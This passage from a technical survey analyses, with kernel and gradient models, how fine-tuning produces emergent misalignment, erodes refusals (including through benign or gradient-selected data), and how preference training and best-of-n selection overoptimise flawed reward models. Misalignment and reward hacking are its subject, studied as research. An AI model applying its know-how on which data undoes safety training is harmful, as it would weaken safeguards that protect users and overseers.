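2. Near the pretrained parameters, the network's gradients change at a bounded rate, both on the fine-tuning examples and on average over the population.
3. The starting error on the fine-tuning examples is small enough, relative to the other quantities, to keep training in the lazy regime. The smaller γ is, the stricter this condition becomes.

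Let R² be the total squared starting error and let σ² be the largest eigenvalue of the table of NTK values between fine-tuning examples. Then

spillover ≥ c γ²R²/σ²

for some universal constant c. No assumption about width or architecture is necessary.

For a linear model, the proof is short and c is ½. A weight change of length D changes the list of fine-tuning outputs by at most σD, so fitting the labels requires D ≥ R/σ. Gradient descent keeps the weight change inside the tangent space, where a change of length D causes an average squared change of at least γ²D² in the population's outputs. Since D ≥ R/σ, this average is at least γ²R²/σ².

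A nonlinear network complicates this in two ways. Its gradients change direction as the parameters move, so part of the update leaves the original tangent space, and its outputs deviate from those of the linearised model. Both deviations are of order R², while the main effect on the outputs is of order R, so when the starting error is small, the deviations are too small to cancel the spillover. Theorists usually use the small parameter movement in lazy training to prove that a network can fit its data, but Awasthi and colleagues use it to prove that the network's outputs must also change on other inputs.

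The guarantee weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. With only s in the training set and only x = (1, 0) in the population, γ² is 0.36 and the bound is 0.18, exactly half of 0.6². Suppose a second training example has features (0.8, −0.6). The two gradients then span the whole plane, including the direction (0, 1), which has no effect on x, so γ is zero and the bound disappears. The actual change on x depends on the second label. If the second output also has to rise by 1, the output on x changes by 1.4, up from 0.6. If it has to fall by 0.75, the output on x doesn't change, so a bound that covers this case can't be above zero.

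This is a serious limitation for emergent misalignment. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, each with many words chosen from a large vocabulary, and the tangent space has a dimension for each possible word at each position in each example. A single combination of these outputs with almost no effect on ordinary conversation would make the bound tiny, even if the labels developers actually use cause a lot of spillover. The theorem is better suited to small edits, such as correcting a handful of facts.

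For linear regression on Gaussian inputs, the bound stays useful for longer. Suppose the inputs have d independent coordinates and the population has c times the variance of the fine-tuning inputs. If there are far fewer than d examples, the guaranteed spillover is proportional to cR²/d, so it grows as the population gets further from the fine-tuning inputs.

### Spillover in small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested their account on synthetic data. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors. They trained a model on 5,000 inputs from two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned it on 8 to 100 examples from A with shifted labels, and measured how much its outputs on B changed. They ran this experiment on a linear model, a two-layer ReLU network and a small network with one attention layer, and averaged every result over 40 trials.

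In one series, each population lay close to its own six-dimensional subspace, and the experimenters varied how many directions the two subspaces had in common. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover rose with the shared fraction:

| Model | Nothing shared | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

In the right-hand column the subspaces coincide, so A and B are the same population and the "spillover" is just the ordinary generalisation that a developer would want. The intermediate cases are more informative, and spillover rose with the overlap there too.

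In a second series, A and B had the same mean but B was more spread out. Spillover grew as B moved further from the fine-tuning examples. This refutes the idea that distant inputs are safe, although the series tested only distant inputs with larger features, like (10, 0) above.

Finally, they penalised movement away from the pretrained parameters. With 100 examples and the attention network, the penalty cut the movement substantially, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large.

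None of these experiments used a language model. They also used Adam, whereas the theorem is about plain gradient descent. Awasthi and colleagues call their account a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment and say that confirming it will take detailed experiments on real models.

### When the path bends

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different side effect, which is that fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Earlier work had suggested that a small set of directions in parameter space controls refusals. A random step in a network with a billion parameters puts only about a millionth of its squared length into any given set of 1,000 directions, so unrelated training ought to miss the ones that control refusals. Springer and colleagues argue that training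 may miss these directions at first and then curve towards them.

A loss with two parameters shows how. Let u control performance on the new task and v control refusals, and let the fine-tuning loss be

−u − g·u·v

Both parameters start at zero. The slope of the loss in the direction v is −gu, which is zero at the start, so v does not move at first. With very small steps, u grows at the rate 1 + gv and v at the rate gu. Early in training, u is about t, where t is the training time, so v is about gt²/2. If the harm from moving v is ½λv², it grows as about λg²t⁴/8.

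The next table uses g = 0.1 and λ = 100. For comparison, it includes the loss −u − 0.05v, which pushes v directly from the start.

| Time t | v, bending path | Harm, bending path | v, direct push | Harm, direct push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.13 | 0.050 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 33 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by about 16 on the bending path and by 4 under the direct push. A developer who checked at t = 0.5 would rank the two runs by harm in the wrong order.

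A kernel model would not predict this harm. Training pushes up the output u + guv, whose gradient at the start is (1, 0). The gradient of v is (0, 1), so the NTK value between the two is zero and the linearised model predicts that v never moves. In the real model, the gradient of u + guv gains a v component as u grows. This raises the kernel value to gu, and that change in the kernel causes all of the harm.

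Springer and colleagues turn this picture into three requirements, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions account for nearly all of the model's sensitivity on a safety skill. They measure this with the Fisher information matrix, which records how fast the output probabilities change as the parameters move in each direction.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient has at most a small component ε in those directions.
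- **Curvature coupling.** The bending of the path towards those directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least γ. (This γ is unrelated to the overlap of Awasthi and colleagues.)

Springer and colleagues also assume that the model starts optimal on the safety skill. The weighted movement in the sensitive directions is then at least γt²/2 − εt, minus a term of order t³, and the harm grows with the square of this movement. The bound gives no information until t reaches 2ε/γ, and it holds only up to some later time that the theorem doesn't specify. The loss of safety is inevitable only for models and tasks that have the curvature coupling, although the paper describes it as "structurally inevitable".

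### Overlapping and orthogonal directions

The two theorems are compatible. Awasthi and colleagues cover fine-tuning whose directions already overlap with those that matter elsewhere, and assume the curvature is too weak to undo the effect. When the overlap is zero, their bound is also zero, and curvature determines what happens. Springer and colleagues also mention the overlapping case, in which harm grows as t² from the start, but they treat it as the easy one. Their theorem describes the start of training, while the spillover bound applies to the end.

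Kernel models can capture delayed harm as well as immediate harm, because even a plain linear regression can satisfy the Alignment Instability Condition. Suppose two training examples have features (2, 1) and (1, −1), both labels are 1, and both weights start at zero. The first example initially pushes the second weight up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, so the first step is along (3, 0). But the first example's error shrinks faster, so the second weight starts to drift as −1.5t² and eventually settles at −1/3. If that weight controls refusals and harm grows with its square, the harm starts as t⁴, and kernel regression predicts it exactly.

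In this regression, the loss is curved but the output is linear in the weights. In Springer's case, as in the loss with u and v, a kernel model starts to fail when the gradients of the output change direction. Measuring delayed harm is therefore not enough to show that kernel models have failed.

Spillover counts any change in the outputs, including an improvement, and the curvature result counts any departure from the original answers on a safety skill. Neither theorem therefore directly concerns misalignment as people usually understand it. Predicting malicious advice in particular also requires knowing the direction of the change, which in a kernel model depends on the sign of k(x, s).

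### Looking for the curvature in language models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets. An AI judge scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. They trained either all the weights or a LoRA, and these are some of the scores:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
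| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random everyday instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 instructions with gradients like those of harmful data | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

They write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but LoRA training on maths did not affect the Llama model. The same maths problems did a lot of damage to Qwen. A theory of side effects has to explain this difference between models as well as the differences between datasets.

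Their measurements on 100 safe answers confirmed that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix. They then calculated an overlap score for each run, which measures how far the weights moved in the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, but not the instructions selected by gradient similarity. In the LoRA runs, the score had no clear relationship with harm.

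These results don't test the curvature argument. The overlap score uses the total change in the weights, which is the same whether the path headed for the sensitive directions at once or bent towards them later. The score also can't be calculated until the run is finished, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance. They didn't calculate the curvature term, which they say would take too much computation, and they didn't measure whether harm grows as t⁴. One row of the table fits a first-order explanation better: selecting instructions by their gradients at the start raised Llama's score under full fine-tuning to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random instructions.

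Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence against that explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 benign examples, and the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. Examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted least, and random examples all did comparable damage. If the initial overlap determined the harm, the examples that conflicted least should have been much safer. But Reddy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 100 benign examples selected by their gradients pushed the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for a random set. The results may disagree because the models and training settings differed, but nobody has yet explained the disagreement.

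Guo and colleagues also measured the Fisher matrix, whose largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. This supports the low-rank requirement. But safety training made the refusal directions about a hundred times flatter, which doesn't fit Springer and colleagues' description of alignment as lying in sharply curved directions. After the benign fine-tuning, sharpness in part of the last layer rose 11-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a pathway near the output that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which is consistent with this conclusion.

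The sharpness figures may have a simpler explanation. They come from the gradients of a refusal's log-probability, which shrink as the refusal becomes more certain. In a choice between two answers, raising the probability of refusal from 90% to 99% reduces the squared gradient by a factor of 100. The flattening may therefore mean only that safety training made the model confident, and the later sharpening only that it lost some of that confidence. Under either explanation, sharpness changes too much during fine-tuning for a single measurement to be treated as fixed.

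### Misalignment that comes late

With a single training example, a kernel model changes its outputs on s and x in a fixed ratio, so misalignment should grow in proportion to the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein did not observe this pattern when they fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on matching secure code. They counted only the extra misalignment that the insecure code caused. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed extra misalignment in both of their runs, and three more showed it in one of two runs.

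In the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. In five of those runs, stopping at that checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the skill. The team had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

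This delay looks like the slow start of Springer's bending path, but a fixed kernel can produce it too. Language models train on cross-entropy, which keeps raising an answer's score after the model gets it right. In a two-way choice, a score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95% and a score of 6 to 99.8%. Raising the score from 3 to 6 hardly improves the skill but doubles the spillover. Weak misalignment could also have been present before the measured onset, because a checkpoint counted as safe if the difference between the insecure and secure versions was not statistically significant.

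Misalignment appeared earlier when the training data was closer to the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned, on average after 39% of the task. Early stopping could never prevent this while keeping 90% of the skill. Their test asks about harm and human safety, which are also at issue in reckless medical advice. A larger kernel value between the training data and the test questions would make misalignment appear earlier, but the two are judged to be close from their content, not from measured gradients.

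In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment rose roughly with the negative logarithm of the training loss in most of their runs. This fits the cross-entropy explanation. For a two-way choice with a high score z, the loss is close to exp(−z), so spillover proportional to z would follow the same pattern. The match can only be rough because real text is never perfectly predictable.

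They also tried to reach a less misaligned solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. On sets of 200 or more questions, no run beat another run with a higher training loss by more than about 4 points out of 100. A kernel model would predict this, because the end point of kernel regression depends on the data and the starting model, not on the schedule. So would a curved model in which every training path leads to the same end point.

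### Artefacts in the data and the tests

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

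Kernel regression doesn't distinguish the property a developer has in mind from correlated properties. If length has a strong direction in the kernel, a model learns it quickly, and the effect on behaviour may have little to do with whether the advice is safe. Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden internal change, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw occasional spikes in the direction of the LoRA weights, but these didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Both theories predict a gradual increase, which doesn't require a sudden internal change.

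Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual misalignment rate depends on a small set of questions, the choice of AI judge and the thresholds for a bad answer, and that it can count lost ability as misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. This is a reason to be careful with correlations between a geometric measure and a single misalignment score, including those of Springer and colleagues. The finding also fits the kernel account fairly well, since k(x, s) varies with x and gives no reason to expect a uniform change.

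### What the starting model reveals

If fixed features explain emergent misalignment, measurements of a model before fine-tuning should predict which answers will change. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on each test question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. This alone doesn't show that similarity to the training data matters, because some questions may get bad answers whatever the training data.

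In a second measurement, which comes closer to the kernel account, similarity before training predicted similarity of change. For each test question, the team calculated how much of its activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. When this share was larger, the question's activation later shifted in a direction more like the shifts of the training prompts. In a middle layer, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. The experiment covered three combinations of model and data, used activations instead of gradients, and measured internal shifts, not harm.

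Reddy and colleagues worked with gradients. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code, and compared each one's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had given to questions unrelated to code. The inner product of two such gradients tells how much a small training step on the code example would raise the probability of the harmful answer. The table gives the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one:

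| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

A value of 0.5 means no difference. With this many examples, sampling noise would rarely move the figures by more than 0.01, so the original Qwen model had a slight tendency in the expected direction and the original Mistral model had one in the opposite direction. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest kernel account, in which the first training steps on insecure code already push the model towards harmful answers.

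The rise after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the kernel changed. The gradient of the loss depends on the model's current errors as well as on its features. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code makes large errors on secure code, and correcting them would reduce the misalignment somewhat by undoing some of the fine-tuning. The scores of the two kinds of code would therefore move apart even if the features stayed fixed. The method is also approximate, because it uses only the last four blocks of the network and compresses the gradients heavily.

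Gradients from an unmodified model were more useful for limiting the ordinary loss of safety during fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to score 939,343 examples in a popular fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned three other models on the rest. Compared with fine-tuning on the full dataset, this lowered the success rate of a standard automated attack from 48% to 37% for one model, from 38% to 30% for another and from 48% to 41% for the third. They tried removing 40% for only one model, and the benefit disappeared.

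These results fit neither theory well. Springer and colleagues developed the curvature argument for harmless data that erodes refusals, but the starting gradients are informative in that case. They and Awasthi's team both attribute emergent misalignment to overlap, but there the starting gradients carry little information or are misleading. A linearity check on a finished run would help settle this. If the linearised model at the fine-tuned weights also favours the harmful answers, the original features are enough to explain them. If only the real network does, the explanation has to include how its features changed.

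## Preference training and reward models with fixed features

The fine-tuning in the last section raised the probability of example answers, while preference training also lowers the probability of some answers. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers.

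Simple models reproduce a typical failure of each method. DPO can shift probability to an answer that nobody preferred, and RLHF can train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### One training step in three factors

A language model gives every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how one gradient step on a training prompt u changes the answers to another prompt o. For answers of a single token and a learning rate η, the log-probabilities change by

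Δ log π(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

with an error of order η². The factors, from right to left, are:

- G(u), the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at u. For cross-entropy this is the predicted probabilities minus the desired ones, so a model that is nearly right learns little.
- K(o, u), the empirical NTK. With one output per token, it is a whole table of values for each pair of prompts, and it converts the gradient at u into logit changes at o.
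- A(o), the effect of the softmax. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising all the logits equally changes nothing.

For longer answers, the formula sums the contributions of all token positions in the training answer, treating the prompt and the preceding tokens together as the input. DPO has two such terms with opposite signs, one for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. Both are multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model separates the pair better than the reference model, a copy saved before DPO began.

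The formula is also useful for fine-tuning without preference data. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on good answers alone, the models also became more likely to answer a question with the answer to a different training question. They suggest this is how fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations.

Adding up the effects of many training steps requires an assumption about the kernel K. Ren and Sutherland consider a constant kernel too strong an assumption for language models. They assume only that a training example's relative influence on other examples stays fairly stable, so the kernel may grow or shrink as long as it links the same examples most strongly.

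They checked this directly in a small network trained on 200 images of handwritten digits. The kernel's size kept changing, but after about 30 passes through the data, the ranking of which digits influenced each other most was largely stable. For language models, computing the full kernel would have taken too much processing, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, inferred from how much the log-probabilities moved. This is weaker evidence, because a lower bound can stay level while the kernel grows, and a kernel's size doesn't determine which answers become more or less likely. The assumption is therefore better suited to explaining which answers move together than to forecasting their probabilities.

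### The squeezing effect

Suppose K is the identity matrix, so the change in each logit depends only on its own entry in the gradient. This holds if we train only the last layer, on a single prompt whose frozen feature vector has length one. Four answers, A to D, have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. One gradient step of size one against D changes D's logit by 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 and raises every other logit by that answer's probability, which is 0.70 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.09 for C.

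| Answer | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

D had only 0.01 to lose, yet A gained 0.10. Most of that gain came from B and C, which the training step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in last-layer training, the penalised answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains. The remaining answers tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the model is already confident and when the penalised answer was unlikely to begin with.

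In the last column, the penalised answer is the model's most likely one, and every other answer gains probability. This may partly explain why DPO works better on answers that the model has just generated. In a fixed dataset, people or other models wrote the rejected answers, which are often very unlikely under the model being trained.

But a DPO step also pushes the chosen answer up, which removes the problem in this example. If B is the chosen answer and D the rejected one, the probability terms in the two gradients cancel. B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the others don't change. The probabilities become 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003, so B's probability doubles. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. Their explanation requires the two pushes to act on different inputs. This happens in longer answers, because after the first token that differs, the model predicts from different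 preceding text. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

### Where the probability went in DPO

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, using models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of answer, including rephrased answers, answers to other questions and scrambled words. In their main example, every kind they tracked became less likely over eight passes through the data, including the chosen and rejected answers themselves. Although no rephrasings appeared in training, the probability of rephrased rejected answers fell faster than that of rephrased chosen ones, as a similarity kernel would predict.

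The missing probability went to the model's most likely tokens. The total log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63. These tokens need not form a good answer, so DPO can reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same decline in the probability of chosen answers on two programming tasks.

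As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO started lowering their probability. They compared this with the usual procedure on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, using two AI judges. The modified version won only 47% of comparisons before DPO, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The other answers also lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts. However, the test covered only one small model, and after two passes Claude 3 Haiku put the win rate at only 52%.

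Later papers propose more specific causes of squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability but which still produce a large, noisy gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow quickly along directions of high curvature, and proposes an optimiser that discourages such curvature.

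### Preferring No to Never can produce Yes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that chosen answers lose probability even when training uses a single prompt and both answers are one token long. This cannot happen under the identity-kernel calculation, so the cause must be something that calculation leaves out.

Their explanation is that DPO also trains the hidden vector from which the last layer computes the logits. A token's logit is the inner product of this hidden vector with the token's own vector. Suppose the token vectors lie on one axis of meaning, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction (−1) − (−2) = 1. A step of length one lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, which widens the gap between them as intended, but it also raises the logit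 of "Yes" by 1.

Real models behaved similarly. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that became more likely. This effect can be dangerous in safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference data to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

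A similarity score predicts which training pairs cause this. The score sums the hidden vectors over each answer's tokens, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. In kernel terms, this is the similarity of the chosen answer to the rejected one minus its similarity to itself. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen answers to the training objective.

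The theory behind the score treats every hidden vector as a free parameter, which is the opposite extreme from freezing the features. A kernel built only from last-layer activations would miss the mechanism entirely. The empirical NTK of the whole network can capture the mechanism's first step because it includes the gradients of the layers that produce the hidden vector.

### An equation for an alignment score

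Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the one-step decomposition to study how a model's alignment score S changes when someone fine-tunes the model on new example answers. S is the probability that the model's answer belongs to a set of acceptable answers, such as those a judge considers safe.

With an identity kernel and single-token answers, their result reduces to

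ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

Let a be the distribution of the model's answers when they are acceptable, b the distribution when they are not, and p the distribution of the training answers. Then

rebound = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²

drive = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) pᵢ

The sum of squared probabilities measures how concentrated a distribution is. It equals 1 if a single answer has all the probability and 0.1 if ten answers share it equally. The drive is positive when the training answers resemble the model's acceptable answers more than its unacceptable ones.

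For example, a model might give safe answers 80% of the time and spread its unsafe answers evenly over ten possibilities. The training data contain none of these answers, so the drive is zero. If the safe answers are also spread evenly over ten possibilities, the rebound is −0.06. If they all follow one template, the rebound is −0.78, and safety erodes 13 times as fast.

The rebound term comes from the part of the cross-entropy gradient that lowers whatever the model currently predicts. The pretrained model doesn't appear in the equation, although the word "rebound" suggests a pull back towards it. If the training answers had the same distribution as the model's own, the drive would cancel the rebound and the model would not change.

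Huang and colleagues tested the equation's qualitative predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They trained models first on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, and safety quickly fell back to its starting level however long the first stage had lasted. Models with emergent misalignment recovered just as quickly, after a few steps of training on benign data. They also compared four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used only ordinary instructions and the models started it equally safe.

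The last result comes closest to testing the rebound, because the team expected ordinary instructions to produce little drive, though they didn't measure this. Instruction data also teach a model to comply, which may push against refusals directly. Huang and colleagues say the two terms are too large to measure in a language model and describe their experiments as evidence of consistency.

More surprisingly, safety should recover faster from the same score if the model has been trained on the same safe answers before. Suppose safety has fallen to 20% and the training answers all follow one template. If the model's remaining safe answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, including the template, the rebound and drive add up to 0.16. If earlier training has left them all on the template, the total is 0.88, so safety recovers 5.5 times as fast. In the experiments, longer initial training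 did lead to faster recovery when checkpoints were matched by score. The same effect occurred with harmful training, where models that had been misaligned and then repaired became misaligned again within a few steps of bad data. A behavioural test would not distinguish these repaired models from ones that had never been misaligned. The kernel is fixed throughout the example, so these effects can be explained without any change in the features.

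### Reinforcement learning and confidence

Ren and Sutherland's analysis excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it samples itself. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the approach to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses the decomposition to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied.

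Tomihari splits the empirical NTK into the last layer's share and the share of the layers below, as in the earlier two-neuron example. The last-layer features of different inputs point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If we consider only the last layer's share and these features have positive inner products, rewarding a token in one context raises that token more than any other in every context. The model sampled the token because it was already fairly likely, so Tomihari argues that training sharpens the model's existing preferences.

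Confidence can grow, however, only if rewards differ between answers or samples are few. If every answer earned the same reward, the updates would cancel on average. For example, with two answers of probability 0.7 and 0.3, sampling the first raises its logit by 0.3, while sampling the second lowers the first's logit by 0.7, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The kernel gives a reason to expect a preference learned in one context to spread to others.

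During GRPO, Pythia-2.8B became steadily more confident about its first token, and its answers became more alike in meaning and style. Tomihari also tried reinforcement learning on the last layer alone, with the features frozen, but this barely raised the reward. Training all the layers afterwards raised the reward faster than a normal run did. So last-layer features were a poor model of this kind of training, though they help explain one of its side effects.

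### Reward models as linear functions

The reward model itself is a more natural place for fixed features. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and attach a new one that outputs a single score. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear in the remaining features, r = θ* · φ, where φ describes a prompt and an answer. People prefer answer 1 to answer 0 with probability

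1/(1 + exp(−θ* · (φ₁ − φ₀)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which most RLHF also uses. Fitting the estimate θ̂ is then a logistic regression on differences between feature lists.

Let Σ be the average of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the n comparisons, a matrix that records how much the compared answers differed in each direction. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

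where d is the number of features and C is a constant. The left-hand side is the typical error on pairs like those in the data, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. For any other difference φ between two answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error in the predicted reward to this quantity times

√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

This second factor, the uncertainty term, is large in directions where the compared answers hardly differed and unbounded in directions where they didn't differ at all.

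Suppose there are two features, and the compared answers typically differ by 1 in the first and by 0.01 in the second. The true weights are (1, −1) and the fitted weights are (1, 2). The true and fitted reward gaps between compared answers typically differ by only 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, so the fit looks excellent on this data. The uncertainty term is 1 for the first direction and 100 for the second, where the fitted weight is off by 3.

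If a language model changes its answers to increase the learned reward as fast as possible, it moves along (1, 2), mostly in the direction the data didn't cover. For every unit of distance, the learned reward rises by 2.24 and the true reward falls by 0.45. This happens without any information about the reward model's weaknesses, because the optimiser moves furthest along the features with the largest fitted weights, and errors can make a weight large only where the data didn't determine it.

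Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons n, there are problems in which choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average. A pessimistic method lowers each answer's score according to how uncertain its reward is. On the same problems, it loses an amount of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features. This guarantee requires the data to cover good answers well enough, because the method can't find a good answer in a region with no comparisons.

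### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection optimises for a learned reward without changing the language model's parameters. The model generates n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward, so n measures how strongly the system optimises.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

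| Answer | Probability | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the model's normal output, learned reward and true quality are positively correlated. The average true quality of the selected answer is 0.74 with one sample, 0.84 with four, 0.76 with 16 and 0.54 with 64. At first, extra samples mostly help the system avoid answer 2. Later they mostly increase the chance of sampling answer 3, which the system selects whenever it is sampled. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

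Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve a version with continuous answers. A Bayesian linear regression learns from noisy examples and gives each input a normal distribution of possible answers with spread s. The system draws k answers from this distribution and scores each by its negative squared distance from a target set by the reward model. It then either picks the top-scoring answer or chooses one at random, with a temperature controlling how strongly the choice favours high scores. The effective regularisation κ determines the regression's bias and spread through the same equation as in the earlier test-error formula.

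If the reward model's target is the correct answer, best-of-k selection has an average squared error of about

(πs²/k²) exp(Δ²/s²)

for large k, where Δ is the distance from the regression's mean to the correct answer. The reason is simple: the closest of k random draws lies at a distance of order 1/k from the target. Ten times as many samples therefore cut the error a hundredfold, though a biased regression starts from a much larger error.

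If the reward model's target is wrong, drawing more samples brings the selected answer closer to that wrong target. Suppose the regression's answers are centred 1 below the truth with a spread of 1, and the reward model's target is 1 above the truth. The squared error is 2 with one sample. It falls to just under 0.5 with about five, because selection offsets the regression's bias, and then climbs back towards 1 as the selected answer approaches the reward model's target.

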